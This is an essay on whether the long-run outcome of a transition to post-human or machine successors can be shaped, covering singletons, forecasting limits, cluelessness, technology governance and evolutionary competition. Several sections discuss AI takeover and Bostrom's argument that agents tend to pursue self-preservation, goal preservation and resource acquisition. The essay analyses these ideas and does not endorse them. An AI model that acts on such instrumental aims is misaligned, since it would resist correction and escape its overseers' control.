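# Can the long-run outcome of a transition to a post-human future be shaped by design?

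## What it would mean to shape a post-human future

A post-human future is one in which the beings who decide what happens on Earth, and perhaps beyond it, are no longer humans of the present kind. They might be people altered beyond recognition by medicine and genetics, human minds running as software, or machines that people built. Philosophers and others who study the long-run future disagree about how likely this change is, how soon it could come, and whether anyone alive before or during it could affect where it leads. Some hold that competition will determine the outcome whatever anyone intends. Others think that whoever holds power at the right moment could set the course of civilisation for millions of years.

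### Beings, end states and who decides

A post-human is a being descended from humans, or made by them, whose capacities lie far outside the present human range. The usual example is an uploaded mind. *The Future of Humanity*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), describes how uploading might work. Microscopes scan a preserved brain slice by slice, software reconstructs the network of neurons from the scans, and a powerful computer runs the network, preserving the original's memories and personality. Such a mind could copy itself in minutes or hours, and might think thousands of times faster than a brain. Human enhancement is a less exotic route. A writer in The Conversation expects the most heavily enhanced people to become, over generations, one or more separate species, living alongside people who refuse the technology and call themselves the real humans.

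A machine successor is an artificial system, or a population of them, that takes over from humans the decisions that set the course of civilisation. A network of AI systems that commanded the armies, ran the courts and allocated the energy would be one, even if people went on living quietly alongside it. The term "post-human" describes what a being can do, whether or not it is in charge. An uploaded mind living under human law would be post-human but not a successor, and machines could take over the decisions without being any wiser than humans.

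An end state is the lasting condition, or narrow range of conditions, in which civilisation settles once the transition is over. An article in The Conversation describes one in the year one million, in which humans like today's survive in smaller numbers, wilderness covers much of the land, and trillions of artificial minds run in data centres, most of which orbit the Sun. An end state can also be a repeating cycle. Bostrom sorts humanity's long-run prospects into extinction, recurrent collapse, a plateau and a posthuman condition. Under recurrent collapse, civilisation repeatedly falls and rebuilds within the same band of development, though he doubts that such a cycle could continue forever.

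*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A democratic world republic would qualify, provided that no independent space colony or alien civilisation lay within reach. A moral code might also qualify if it spread to everyone because its followers favoured one another. A singleton might make an end state last because it could choose a course and keep to it, whereas competition might drive rival powers towards an outcome almost none of them wanted.

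Technological maturity is the point at which inventors have discovered essentially every possible technology. A state that had reached it would therefore never face a rival with an unforeseen kind of weapon.

### Three senses of "by design"

The phrase "by design" can describe very different levels of ambition. Someone might hope to specify an outcome as an architect specifies a building, by deciding in detail what the end state should contain and making the world match. That requires a detailed idea of what is worth having, and enough power to bring it about and make it last after the designer is gone.

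Choosing among outcomes requires less than designing one. A railway signalman who sends a train down one of two existing tracks doesn't design the town at the end of either. He only needs to know where each track leads and to control the switch.

Shifting the probabilities of outcomes is an even weaker requirement. A city that pays for flu vaccines cannot predict which residents will avoid illness that winter, but it can expect fewer of them to fall ill. Shaping the future, in the sense that matters to the debate, only means changing the probabilities of different end states in a foreseeable direction.

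Suppose civilisation could settle into any of several end states, where end state *i* has probability *p*ᵢ and value *v*ᵢ. The expected value of the future is the sum of *p*ᵢ*v*ᵢ. An action that changes each *p*ᵢ to *q*ᵢ changes the expected value by the sum of (*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)*v*ᵢ. For example, if there are two equally likely end states, worth 100 and 20 on some scale, the expected value is 60. Raising the probability of the better one to 51 per cent raises the expected value to 60.8.

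*Visualizations of the significance* (Jakob, 2022), a forum post about the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, lists three ways an action can change the odds. The action can move probability from worse scenarios to better ones, eliminate a bad scenario, or create a new good one. Eliminating a bad scenario requires no opinion about which of the remaining scenarios will come about.

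Even a good argument that nobody could draw up a blueprint for the year one million does not refute the claim that somebody could make a permanent tyranny less likely. But shaping the future in this modest sense is hard to verify, because a person who raises the chance of a good end state from 50 to 51 per cent will never find out whether the effort made the difference. Claims to have shaped the far future therefore rest almost entirely on reasoning about causes rather than on a record of results.

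### When an influence lasts

The standard objection to all such claims is that effects fade until the long-run outcome is what it would have been anyway. History gives this some support, since civilisation has always been in flux and few ancient choices seem to have had definite lasting effects. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill replies that past flux does not show that flux will continue. A roulette ball, for example, moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in a slot.

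An influence avoids the objection only if it meets three conditions. It must be path-dependent, so that it could easily not have occurred if history had gone differently. It must be persistent, lasting in expectation for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's future, assuming that future is long. And its effect on expected value must be predictable, so that knowing about the influence changes one's estimate of how good civilisation will be, even in the very distant future. MacAskill calls this combination persistent path-dependence.

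Many writers speak instead of lock-in, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill credits the best definition to Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, but he finds the word awkward. It suggests that changing course is impossible, whereas some of the cases he most wants to capture involve rulers who could change course at any time and never do. It also suggests that society stops changing. If the United States or China came to dominate the world after someone built superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, government might still change a great deal, but the long-run prospects could differ depending on which country had won.

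Human extinction seems to meet two of the three conditions easily, since it could result from a single war or engineered pandemic and no later generation of humans could undo it. The third condition, predictable value, is harder to meet than most people assume. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not rebuild civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years the Earth has left. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the cosmos at about half. If both chances are even, the region stays empty about one time in four. That fits his suggestion that, for someone who expects the replacements to be as good as humans, preventing extinction might be worth 75 per cent less than it first appears. These numbers are one philosopher's guesses, but even without them, someone who expected much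 better replacements could not count human extinction as a long-run loss.

An AI takeover that killed every human would probably leave behind a growing civilisation of machines, so anyone who calls it a long-run disaster is comparing the quality of a machine-run future with that of a human-run one. MacAskill sees no strong reason to allow that comparison but rule out comparisons between different human-run futures. A sceptic could reply that human-run futures are far more like each other than like a machine-run one. MacAskill responds that human-run futures probably also vary dramatically in value, which is a claim about ethics as much as about forecasting.

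A constitution is a more doubtful case. The founders of the United States could easily have failed to agree on theirs, and its liberal principles have survived in recognisable form for nearly 250 years. That is about one four-thousandth of the lifespan of a civilisation that lasts a million years, so the constitution has not yet met the condition of persistence. Forethought's essay describes one way it still might. If the United States built superintelligence first, and the institutions that followed used AI to enforce the same liberal ideas indefinitely, the founders would have steered the far future in a direction they preferred. MacAskill offers this only as a possibility. Even if it happened, a critic could fairly call it luck, because the founders could foresee the direction of their influence but nothing about how it would be preserved.

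Institutions can also outlive their purpose. Jakob recalls from MacAskill's book a charity for Scots in London, founded when Scots there were poor and faced discrimination. It still operates, although that need has gone. The founders would presumably want a change of strategy, but they are no longer around to make one.

Most fashions in dress don't shape the long-run future, because they fade within a generation or two. Men surely came to wear neckties, rather than something else, by historical accident. If people and their descendants kept wearing them for the next million years, the influence of that accident would be both path-dependent and persistent, but it would give nobody a reason to think better or worse of the future.

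### Prediction and steering

Whether anyone can predict the end state is independent of whether anyone can shape it, as the example of a ball on uneven ground illustrates.

| | Someone acting now can shift the odds in a foreseeable direction | Nobody acting now can do so |
|---|---|---|
| **An onlooker can predict the end** | A ball just off the crest of a ridge with familiar slopes. It will roll left, because nobody intends to touch it, but a nudge would send it right. | A ball in a bowl. Wherever it starts, it comes to rest at the bottom. |
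| **An onlooker cannot predict the end** | A ball balanced on the crest of the same ridge, beside a person who has yet to decide which way to push. | A ball on a ridge whose slopes lie in fog. A push settles which valley it reaches, but nobody can tell which push leads where. |

Believers in washing out have in mind the ball in the bowl, whose route may be unpredictable even though its resting place is not. Bostrom similarly remarks that a traveller's whereabouts may be uncertain an hour into her journey but quite certain after five, when she has arrived. He applies this idea to technology in his Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that civilisation will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, so long as research does not effectively stop. He compares research to pouring sand into a box, where the choice of spot decides which pile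 rises first, but the whole box fills if the pouring continues. He adds that what people do with those capabilities may depend on the order in which they arrive, on laws and customs, on individual choices and on chance. The capabilities civilisation ends up with could therefore be like the ball in the bowl, even if its use of them is like a ball on a ridge.

Shaping the long-run future requires a conditional forecast, of the form "if we do this, that becomes more likely". Path-dependence alone is not enough. Which of two brothers inherited a medieval throne may have altered all later history, but nobody at the time could have predicted how. A plain forecast of how things will turn out is neither necessary nor sufficient. People who know what each of their options would lead to can shape the outcome, even if they cannot yet forecast it because they have not decided what to do. A forecast also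 gives them no way to change the outcome if every option leads to the same one.

### An old question and three means of influence

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler proposed in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, that humans were creating their own successors. People would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and machines would treat them kindly because they depended on humans even to reproduce. He allowed that this dependence might one day end, and he called the outcome "simply a question of time". He closed by urging his readers to destroy every machine at once, adding that if they found this impossible, their servitude had already begun. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this, but the letter makes a real point about timing, since humans have some control over machines for as long as machines need them. In *Artificial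 Life*, the physicist Farmer and the lawyer Belin (1991) predicted that within fifty to a hundred years people would probably create organisms able to reproduce and to evolve away from their initial form. They called the arrival of artificial life "an inevitability that we must shape". In their view, humans would set the organisms' form and innate drives at the outset, and perhaps only then. They warned that once self-reproducing war machines were in place, dismantling them might be impossible even if everyone came to want it.

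People could try to change the odds of different long-run outcomes in three broad ways. They could try to influence the kind of transition, meaning which successor comes first, in what order the technologies arrive, and whether one actor or many control them. A government might fund brain emulation ahead of other routes to machine intelligence. They could also try to change the pace of innovation as a whole or of one technology relative to another, as when states hold back a weapon until a defence against it exists. Finally, those affected could negotiate treaties between states, terms between enhanced people and holdouts, or bargains between humans and the machines.

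## Can the end state be predicted?

Each of these means of influence depends on a forecast. A government that funds brain emulation to improve the long-run outcome needs some idea of what emulated minds would do. Several writers have argued that nobody can have such an idea, some because the outcome depends on discoveries that nobody has yet made, and others because it depends on minds that humans could not understand.

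### Knowledge that does not exist yet

The philosopher Karl Popper argued against historicism, his name for the belief that history develops by necessity, according to laws, towards a fixed end. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* reproduces the five steps of his argument, as he gave them in 1957. His premises are that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history, that no scientific theory of historical development can support such predictions, and that historicists pursue an impossible aim.

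The argument depends mostly on its second step. Popper defended this step informally by saying that people cannot anticipate today what they will know only tomorrow. Anyone in 1900 who could describe penicillin, how to make it and what it does to bacteria would already have discovered it. He also claimed a formal proof, published in 1982, that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results. One predictor might still forecast the results of a slower or simpler one, but a whole society has no outsider to do this for it, so Popper concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge.

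This defence applies better to the content of a discovery than to the fact that someone will make it. Battery makers can't describe the chemistry they will use in twenty years, yet they can reasonably expect cheaper batteries. Bostrom's conjecture that civilisation will eventually obtain every important capability is a similar forecast, since it doesn't require an account of how any future machine works. Existing knowledge also lets us predict some limits. If physicists are right about the speed of light, no future civilisation will get a message to the Andromeda galaxy in less than about two and a half million years. Popper's argument doesn't rule out forecasts like these, but they leave out most of what anyone would want to know about an end state, such as who lives in it and whether their lives go well.

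According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper rejected the common historicist argument that, since astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead, a mature social science should be able to predict revolutions. He argued that most scientific predictions are conditional, and that astronomers can make unconditional ones only because the solar system is isolated, stationary and recurrent, which human society is not. He added that a trend is no substitute for a law, because it may reverse when the conditions behind it change. The growth rate of the world's population, for instance, rose for most of two centuries and then began to fall in the late 1960s, so anyone who had treated the rise as a law would have badly overestimated today's population.

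Popper's argument allows conditional predictions. He wrote that it rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences them, and that economists could still test claims about what happens under given conditions. He advised reformers to pursue one specific goal at a time, watch for unintended effects and correct them, and relieve known ills instead of building society to a blueprint. This approach, which he called piecemeal social engineering, rules out specifying an end state in detail but allows trying to make some outcomes more likely. However, it depends on being able to correct mistakes, which may not be possible after a change in who makes civilisation's decisions.

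### Minds unlike the forecaster's

Popper's argument would apply even to a future run entirely by humans. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge (1993) gave a reason the future may be unpredictable that is specific to minds greater than human ones. He observed that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection works, whereas humans can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Beings more intelligent than humans would bring another jump of that kind and would create beings more intelligent still. At that point, which Vinge called the Singularity, forecasters would have to discard their models. He thought writers of technically careful science fiction had felt the effect first, as an "opaque wall across the future".

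Some superhuman minds would probably be harder to predict than others. Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like a human's running much faster. At a million times human speed, it would do a century of thinking in under an hour, which is startling but imaginable. A strongly superhuman mind would differ in kind. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever reach a human insight. If it would not, then a human who thought for longer might never reach the insights of a strongly superhuman mind.

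Yet Vinge himself made forecasts about both the arrival of superhuman intelligence and what would follow. Relying largely on the trend in computer hardware, he said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Popper distrusted this sort of extrapolation, though 2030 has not yet passed. Vinge also expected the new minds to be able to copy and merge parts of themselves and to communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech allows. His comparison with animals also leaves room for partial forecasts. A crow has no idea why a farmer grows wheat, but it can learn that he will chase it off the field. However, it learns this from repeated encounters with farmers, and humans have no such experience with superhuman minds.

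In *The Disconnection Thesis* (2013), the philosopher David Roden reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the new beings would be cleverer than people. He starts from the Wide Human, a planet-wide network of biological humans and their languages, institutions, cities, domesticated animals and machines. A thing belongs to the network if it can't keep functioning without the network and contributes something to it, so a toothbrush counts. A "wide descendant" of the network is anything that a part of the network, or an earlier wide descendant, brought about through a technically mediated process. Genetically altered children and artificial minds could both qualify.

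Roden's disconnection thesis holds that a wide descendant becomes posthuman when technical alteration enables it to function and reproduce independently of the human network. Its own wide descendants are posthuman too. The test is independence, whereas the more usual definition is based on exceptional capacities. An uploaded mind that still relied on human engineers for electricity would fail Roden's test however fast it thought.

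Roden argues that nobody could predict what a disconnection would be like. Many technologies with little in common might cause one, and only a working model can show for certain that an untried technology is feasible. But once someone has built that model, the disconnection may be about to begin. He concludes that disconnections are probably "diachronically emergent", meaning that they result from a process extended over time and that an observer cannot infer them from its starting point but has to let it run. He compares this to the nineteenth-century work of Boole and Frege on formal logic, which later supplied the basis for the syntax of programming languages. No forecaster of their day could have guessed its global effects.

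Roden concludes that people whose technology might produce posthumans ought to consider whether the result would be good, but can't do so until posthumans exist. If people have an interest in making that assessment, he reasons, they have an interest in making posthumans or becoming posthuman themselves. A cautious reader will object that this is a reason to stop. Roden answers that the strictest precautionary rule, which forbids any technology with uncertain long-range effects, would forbid almost every technological decision, including the decision to give a technology up. A milder rule would have regulators flag dangerous lines of research, but the evidence they needed would arrive only when the process was ready to disconnect. Roden developed these ideas at length in *Posthuman Life* (2014). The book's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews takes from it that people might not recognise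 the transition until after it had happened.

Roden sets a very high standard of evidence, though. A working model may be the only sure way to show that something is feasible, but people can have good grounds for thinking so well before one exists. In 1940, five years before the first atomic bomb test, the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a uranium bomb was feasible and warned of its radiation and the civilians it would kill. People also have interests besides knowing. If the only way to find out whether a mushroom is poisonous is to eat it, curiosity is a reason to eat it, but the risk of being poisoned is a much stronger reason not to. Roden claims only that seeking to create posthumans is compatible with a reasonable degree of caution, which is much weaker than recommending it.

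He is also less pessimistic than Vinge about what could happen afterwards. He sees no reason to think posthumans would be incomprehensible in principle, and suggests that some beings might be able to think in both human and posthuman ways and so act as interpreters. Once observers had seen one disconnection, they could begin to predict others of the same type, though this would be little help to anyone hoping to influence the first.

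### What a weaker player can foresee

A club chess player watching a grandmaster play a beginner can be almost sure who will win without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 400 points gives about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The forecast of the winner becomes more reliable as the gap in ability grows, even though the moves become harder to guess.

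The chess forecast has support that a forecast about post-humans would lack, so it is a weaker answer to Vinge than it seems. The rules of chess define winning, both players want to win, and the ratings summarise the results of many earlier games. Even then, the club player knows only that the beginner will probably lose, not where the pieces will end up. No such rules define what post-humans would count as winning.

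In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A very intelligent machine might want only to calculate the digits of pi, so an onlooker could infer very little about its aims from its intelligence alone. Bostrom still gives three grounds for predicting what such an agent would want.

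One basis for predicting an artificial agent's goal is the competence of its designers. If they can build an agent that stably pursues the goal they choose, anyone who knows who they are and what they want can predict that goal before the agent exists. The prediction fails if the designers make a mistake or install a different goal from the one they intended. Bostrom warns that the orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible in principle and does not imply that it is easy to give a machine a goal that respects human interests. He thinks a goal such as calculating pi would probably be technically easier to build in.

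Inheritance is a second basis for prediction. A faithful emulation of a human brain might keep the original person's motives, and some might survive even after engineers enhanced it to superintelligence. Someone who knew that person would then know something about the successor. But Bostrom cautions that scanning, later operation or enhancement could easily corrupt the emulation's values. A forecaster would also need to know whose brain would be emulated first.

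The third requires no knowledge of the agent's final goal. Bostrom argues that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These aims include staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, and acquiring better technology and more resources. Even an agent that wanted to make exactly 32 paperclips might keep gathering resources to recheck that it had made 32. This kind of prediction is more useful for more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to recognise what would serve their goals.

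There are considerable exceptions to these predicted aims. An agent might change its own goals so that others could trust its promises, and it might leave resources alone if rivals of similar power had already claimed them. Bostrom admits that nobody fully understands how the presence of other superintelligences would affect these aims. He also says that we can predict a superintelligence's aims but not its specific actions, since it might exploit physics that humans have not discovered.

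For a singleton with mature technology and no rivals, the argument yields something like a forecast of an end state. Bostrom expects that, for an extremely wide range of goals, such an agent would send out self-copying probes, and its infrastructure would spread in a rough sphere until the expansion of the universe put the remaining matter out of reach. But he would expect much the same sphere whether the agent wanted to calculate pi or fill the galaxies with happy people, so the forecast doesn't help distinguish a good end state from a bad one. That requires predictions based on design or inheritance, the two grounds that depend most on things going to plan.

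All three also assume something that has goals. Roden imagines descendants who no longer think in terms of beliefs and desires, and it is unclear how anyone would apply Bostrom's method to them. A separate problem arises when many agents live together. We can know what each of them wants without being able to predict what they will jointly produce, just as drivers who all want to get home can end up in a traffic jam.

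### Predicting the effect of one intervention

Changing the odds requires only a conditional forecast, which can be much easier to make. If the grandmaster agrees to start without a queen, the beginner's chances improve, and the club player knows this without foreseeing any more of the game. Popper's argument allows predictions of this kind. But players know what a queen is worth because they have seen how thousands of games turned out, and nobody has seen the end of even one post-human transition. Anyone planning to intervene in one has to work out by argument alone whether they would raise or lower the odds of the outcome they want.

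Predicting the end state raises the problem that philosophers call cluelessness. Most consequences of any action are unpredictable when a person decides whether to take it, and they may matter far more than the foreseeable ones. Helping an old woman across the road might change whom she meets that afternoon and, through a long chain of accidents, lead to the birth of a dictator in the next century.

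In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves argues that cases like this don't prevent us from deciding what to do. For every story in which helping leads to the dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past does. A person who gives the two stories equal probability can let them cancel out and decide based on the remaining effects. Greaves calls such cases "simple" and defends this reasoning against the philosopher James Lenman.

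Complex cases are harder because a person has definite reasons to expect large effects in each direction and no good way to weigh them. Suppose a foundation is deciding whether to fund research that would let people live for three hundred years. People who expected to see the distant future might take better care of it. But dictators would also live longer, and old prejudices might take longer to die out. These considerations differ in kind and do not match one to one, so the foundation cannot simply assume that they cancel out.

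In the earlier example of two end states worth 100 and 20, moving one percentage point of probability to the better one added 0.8 to the expected value. Suppose the foundation's evidence is compatible with anything from a two-point shift toward the worse state to a three-point shift toward the better one. The change in expected value could then be anywhere from −1.6 to +2.4, so the foundation does not know whether it is positive or negative. Its evidence gives no reason to settle the question by taking the midpoint, which is positive.

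Philosophers disagree about how far the problem extends. A discussion note, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, rejects Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases and concludes that cluelessness is more troublesome than she believes. Trammell (2019), in *Simplifying Cluelessness*, formally models the problem with ordinary precise probabilities, for readers who distrust ranges like the one above. He still thinks orthodox decision theory cannot handle it. If either is right, supporters of an intervention in a post-human transition would have to give a plausible account of its benefits and also explain why equally plausible accounts of harm should count for less.

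History gives little reason for confidence that the end state can be predicted. In *Technological revolutions*, Bostrom (2007) names three obstacles to judging a technological revolution near its start. Its long-term effects are unpredictable, the role of human choice in bringing it about is problematic, and it may change culture and perhaps even human nature along with material conditions. His earlier summary, *Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions* (2006), gives examples. Farming at first worsened nutrition while the population grew rapidly, and denser populations later sped up cultural and technological development. Gutenberg's press helped bring about the Reformation and the scientific revolution, and printers later used an improved version of it to mass-produce *Mein Kampf*.

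The last of the three obstacles raises a problem that better forecasting would not solve. A hunter-gatherer who foresaw the history of farming would still have judged it by a hunter-gatherer's values, while the farmers' descendants judge it by values that farming helped to form. The gap between the two sets of values could be much wider in a post-human transition. In the précis, Bostrom suggests asking how well today's methods of ethical assessment would have worked if people had applied them just before earlier revolutions. He expects this to encourage modesty and to direct attention to the institutions that gather information and make decisions, since these can respond to surprises.

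### Acting before the effects are clear

Waiting for better information makes a technology harder to change. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people could still change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to see why they should. By the time the harm is plain, so many other things depend on the technology that change has become slow and expensive.

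Leaded petrol shows how the full harm of a technology can become clear only after the technology has become hard to replace. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a General Motors engineer, found that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking, and the fuel went on sale in the United States in 1923. Dropping it then would have been fairly cheap, because few engines needed it and alcohol could also reduce knocking. After several refinery workers died of lead poisoning in 1924, the manufacturer suspended sales and the Surgeon General appointed a committee of experts. The committee reported in 1926 that it found no good grounds for a ban, and manufacturers spent the following decades designing engines around the fuel. By the late 1970s researchers had linked much lower levels of lead to harm in children's brains, but the United States did not finish removing it from petrol for road vehicles until 1996.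 Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

Even early on, however, people knew something of the danger. In 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead from exhausts would poison the public so gradually that people would hardly notice. The committee cautioned that longer exposure might reveal harm its short study had missed, and it asked for further research, which the government did not fund. Nobody in 1926 could have predicted the eventual damage, but officials had enough warning to pay for regular blood tests and keep the alternatives in use.

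Collingridge's own remedy was similar. Since decision-makers will often be wrong, he advised them to prefer technologies whose faults they can detect early and correct cheaply. Later writers developed this idea into "anticipatory governance". David Guston's *Understanding "Anticipatory Governance"* (2014) distinguishes anticipation from prediction and describes anticipation as building capacity. A hospital that rehearses for a train crash isn't predicting one, and much of what the staff practise would also be useful after an earthquake. Guston's programme has researchers and members of the public work through several plausible futures while the technology is still easy to change, to find out which preparations would help in many of them.

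In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann objects that people doing this sort of exercise can begin with an "if", such as "if engineers could one day enhance the brain", and within a few sentences be debating the consequences as though the engineers had already succeeded. Remote possibilities then take attention away from existing problems. His objection is fair against vivid scenarios that nobody has tested, but weaker against preparation that requires few resources and would be useful in any case.

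Anticipation works best when the first mistakes are small and leave time to respond. Leaded petrol did harm for some seventy years, but governments still had the power to ban it, and eventually did. If a machine successor had taken over their decisions in the meantime, a blood test that revealed the damage would have helped only if the successor cared about the result.

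## The argument that competition decides the outcome

Biologists can often predict an outcome while knowing almost nothing about the individual organisms involved. Without testing the bacteria on a hospital ward, a doctor can predict that heavy use of one antibiotic will leave mostly resistant strains. If similar reasoning applies to uploaded minds, machines and the societies they form, we could predict something about the end state without understanding any superhuman mind. That end state would also be hard to shape by design, because the founders' wishes would matter only until something that spread faster appeared.

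### How a rare variant takes over

The argument has four premises:

1. Post-humans and machine successors will differ from one another in ways that they pass on to copies, descendants or imitators.
2. Some variants will spread faster than others, because they reproduce more, earn more or win more conflicts.
3. A variant that keeps spreading faster than its rivals eventually makes up almost the whole population.
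4. Nobody will be able to stop this process or change which variants do best.

The end state would then consist of whatever spreads best, whether or not anyone wanted it.

Simple arithmetic supports the third premise. Suppose a variant makes up a share *x*₀ of the population and grows by a factor of 1 + *s* per generation relative to everyone else. After *t* generations its share *x*ₜ satisfies

*x*ₜ/(1 − *x*ₜ) = (1 + *s*)ᵗ · *x*₀/(1 − *x*₀).

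A variant that starts at one in a million and has a 1 per cent advantage per generation takes about 1,390 generations to reach half the population, because 1.01¹³⁹⁰ is about a million. Hardly anyone would notice it for most of that time. It makes up only 1 per cent of the population after 930 generations, but reaches half 460 generations later and 99 per cent after another 460. Reaching half would take nearly 35,000 years with human generations of 25 years, but under four years for uploaded minds that copied themselves once a day.

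The calculation assumes that the advantage lasts. If the 1 per cent advantage became a disadvantage after 700 generations, the variant would have reached only about one in a thousand of the population and would start to decline. Luck also matters while a variant is rare. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane showed in the 1920s that a single new mutant with a 1 per cent advantage has only about a 2 per cent chance of escaping early extinction, because its first few carriers may leave no descendants. Most of the disagreement, however, is about whether successors would vary in heritable ways and whether anyone could intervene.

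### A world with nobody in it

The best-known pessimistic version of the argument is *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004). Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution has produced ever more complex and conscious beings and will probably go on improving things. He thinks the past record is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because anyone able to consider the question would live on a planet where life had survived, even if it had died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began.

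In the first of Bostrom's two scenarios, uploaded minds begin to buy abilities that they used to have themselves. An upload stops doing arithmetic because a specialist module does it more cheaply. Later it pays for a language module to put its thoughts into words, and finally for an executive module to make its decisions. Uploads who prefer to do these things themselves gradually lose ground to more efficient competitors. The process could end in an enormously rich and complicated society that contained no conscious beings. Bostrom thinks a mind on silicon could matter just as much as a biological one, so he does not object to machines replacing biological humans, but he worries that nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth.

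In the second scenario, the workers remain conscious but give up humour, love, games, music and friendship, because none of these help them compete. They spend their lives on repetitive work that improves some measure of output only in the eighth decimal place.

People have always competed and still tell jokes, which Bostrom attributes to unusual present conditions. People evolved to want sex and children rather than as many descendants as possible, so few men donate to every sperm bank they can. Human reproduction is also slow, and average incomes have risen because the economy has grown faster than the population. Uploads might remove both of these limits on reproduction. A population of uploads that doubled every day would grow a thousandfold in ten days, and no economy could grow that fast. Even settling space in every direction at the speed of light would not help for long, since the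 resources within reach would grow only polynomially while the population grew exponentially. Unless someone restricted copying, average income would fall towards subsistence, and few could afford hobbies.

Bostrom doubts that art and jokes would survive as a way of showing off, as the peacock's tail has, though he can't rule it out. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, and uploads could reproduce without them. Uploads could also hire an auditor to inspect their abilities directly. And some extravagant displays have little value in themselves, such as ceremonies in which rival chiefs destroy their own property.

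He thinks the outcome could be bad even if those who still cared about such things survived. Their numbers might not shrink, but if their share of the world's resources fell towards zero, he would count the lost opportunity as a disaster.

Bostrom considers two remedies. One is to stop more competitive variants from arising. Error-correcting codes could make the copying of uploads almost perfect, but new combinations of modules, mental enhancements or ordinary learning might still change what an upload wanted. In any case, some people alive today would happily give up leisure to multiply. His preferred remedy is to change which variants do best, for instance by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that keep a full mental life. A single country that did this would fall behind rivals that didn't, and might abandon the policy as soon as it foresaw this. He concludes that only a singleton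 could control evolution.

This conclusion is conditional. Bostrom says there is no strong reason to think either that the default course is dystopian or that it isn't. He also warns that a singleton could become a permanent, worldwide tyranny. His scenarios are a good answer to the assumption that competition will always reward what people value, but they don't show how likely the bad outcome is.

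### A race between the stars

The economist Robin Hanson makes much more specific predictions in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). He imagines settlers who send out "seeds", craft that can start a colony at a distant star or other source of material. Each colony grows for a while and then launches its own seeds. Hanson assumes that technology has stopped improving, that settlers' values vary or can change, that colonies act independently, and that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so the first to arrive gets it.

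Under these assumptions he doesn't need to know what most settlers want. Some will happen to choose the strategy that moves them outwards fastest, and after enough generations only their descendants will be at the leading edge. Let *x* be the distance between successive colonies and *T* the time between their foundings. Settlers at the edge must behave as if they were maximising the speed *x*/*T*, subject to each colony founding at least one other on average. If any could found more than one on average, they could found fewer in order to spread faster, and so pull ahead.

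In Hanson's model, each colony at the edge therefore produces one successor on average, however many seeds it launches. If only one seed in a thousand survives the journey, the colony launches a thousand. Toughness is also very valuable in the model. A trillion ordinary seeds are worth only as much as a million that penetrate twice as well, or a thousand that penetrate four times as well. This is because, when the danger is constant along the way, halving it raises a one-in-a-trillion chance of survival to its square root, one in a million.

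The title refers to the waste that such a race could involve. Settlers under pressure to move faster may use more and more of what they find to move on, leaving less for anything else. But this pressure takes many generations to work. *Space races*, a later paper on the fastest ways to settle the universe, contrasts Hanson's short hops with long-range settlement, in which a civilisation sends probes much farther and there are few generations. Selection would then have much less opportunity to change the settlers, although competition inside the civilisation might still alter its strategy.

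The assumption that colonies act independently matters even more. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the mix of "personalities" (goals and habits of behaviour) among our descendants will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Biologists can predict so much from selection because creatures coordinate only within bodies and small groups. An agreement among the settlers before they left could therefore make his model's predictions irrelevant.

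### Did anyone choose farming?

Hanson's colonies don't exist, so the argument has to be tested against history. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi uses the spread of agriculture. He defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition between actors drives the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future isn't necessarily bad, and a compromise that leaves every party slightly dissatisfied doesn't count as one.

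Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so they could support more people. When their growing numbers brought them into conflict with hunter-gatherers over land, they tended to win. Over thousands of years hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Early farming brought poorer nutrition and more disease, so Assadi thinks most people would probably have rejected it in a vote, but nobody in the Stone Age could have organised one.

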